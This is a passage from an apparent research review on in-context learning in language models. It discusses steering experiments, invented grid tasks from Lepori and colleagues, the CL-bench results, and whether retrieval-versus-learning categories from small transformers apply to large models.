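Suppose $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the model answers in character 12% of the time after four examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to four, and steering that subtracts 2 increases it to 36. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change how many examples it takes to shift the model's behaviour.

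The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. In the question-and-answer format, Yan and colleagues' persona weights correlated at 0.92 with the belief implied by the model's answers.

Bigelow and colleagues take the retrieval view, interpreting the examples as evidence that reweights concepts learned in training. But any process that steadily raises the log odds of one answer would produce a similar S-shaped curve. The formula also worked for a task that used the dataset on which random labels had hurt GPT-J most. In this task, they permuted the labels of financial sentences, so the model had to learn a mapping that conflicted with the labels' usual meaning. Because the formula fits both cases, a good fit does not distinguish retrieval from learning.

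The steering results are stronger evidence that a direction in the hidden states influences the answer, but steering typically worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect in some other models.

### Newly invented tasks

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about training data by inventing a task for each prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned common words at random to the points of a grid or line with 16 or 25 positions. The models saw only a long sequence of words, each a neighbour of the one before. As the sequence grew, the hidden states of neighbouring words became more similar, until the hidden states reflected the layout. Since the assignment was random, the models could not have stored it during training.

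Using the layout was much harder. After the sequence of moves, the prompt gave up to ten examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and then a new word to apply it to. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters mostly failed, and the better results on the smaller grid were only around 40% accuracy. When the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, had some success but were not reliable.

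A model can therefore encode a new structure in its hidden states clearly enough for researchers to detect it, but still be unable to use it. This is a reason to be cautious about all observational evidence from hidden states, including the persona weights.

*CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts that supply knowledge a model should not have from training. The best model in its February 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Scores on realistic new material go out of date quickly, and this one describes an earlier generation of models. It also does not separate retrieval from learning, because a model can fail a task's grading criteria, about 17 on average, for many reasons.

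### How far the small-model categories carry over

There is a good case that the categories apply to language models. Web text plausibly contains some very common tasks and a long tail of rare ones, much like the training mixtures on which Yan and colleagues' small networks both retrieved and learned tasks. Language models also show both behaviours. Random labels often make little difference when the inputs fit a familiar task, but models can also handle abstract labels, reversible ciphers and random strings in ways that stored answers cannot explain. They perform worse on rare tokens, much as linear attention needs longer contexts to recover directions that were rare in training.

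The objection is that, without a list of tasks, whether a model retrieves or learns a task depends on what counts as one task. Labelling reviews as 0 or 1 and copying random strings may both combine something familiar with something new. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, an October 2026 paper, describes another intermediate case, in which a model carries out a task absent from training by chaining subtasks that training covered. Retrieval from a list of whole tasks doesn't account for this case, which roughly corresponds to learning within the span of the training tasks in regression.

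*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) asks how learning a new task depends on its relationship to the training tasks. This question suits the evidence better than a strict choice between retrieval and learning. The experiments show which parts of a particular task a model must already know and which it can pick up from examples, but they do not show that a language model as a whole lies at some point between the retrieval predictor and the general predictor.

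Researchers could restore the missing baselines by planting artificial tasks in a language model's training text. They might add sequences from a known set of Markov chains, written in invented words at controlled frequencies, and hold out other chains of the same kind. They could then write formulas for both ideal predictors on the planted data. If the model moved from retrieval to general learning as the number of planted chains grew, as small transformers do, that would be direct evidence that these categories apply to language models too. If it handled held-out chains well even with very few planted ones, it would probably be using a procedure learned from the rest of its training text, a kind of data the small experiments leave out.
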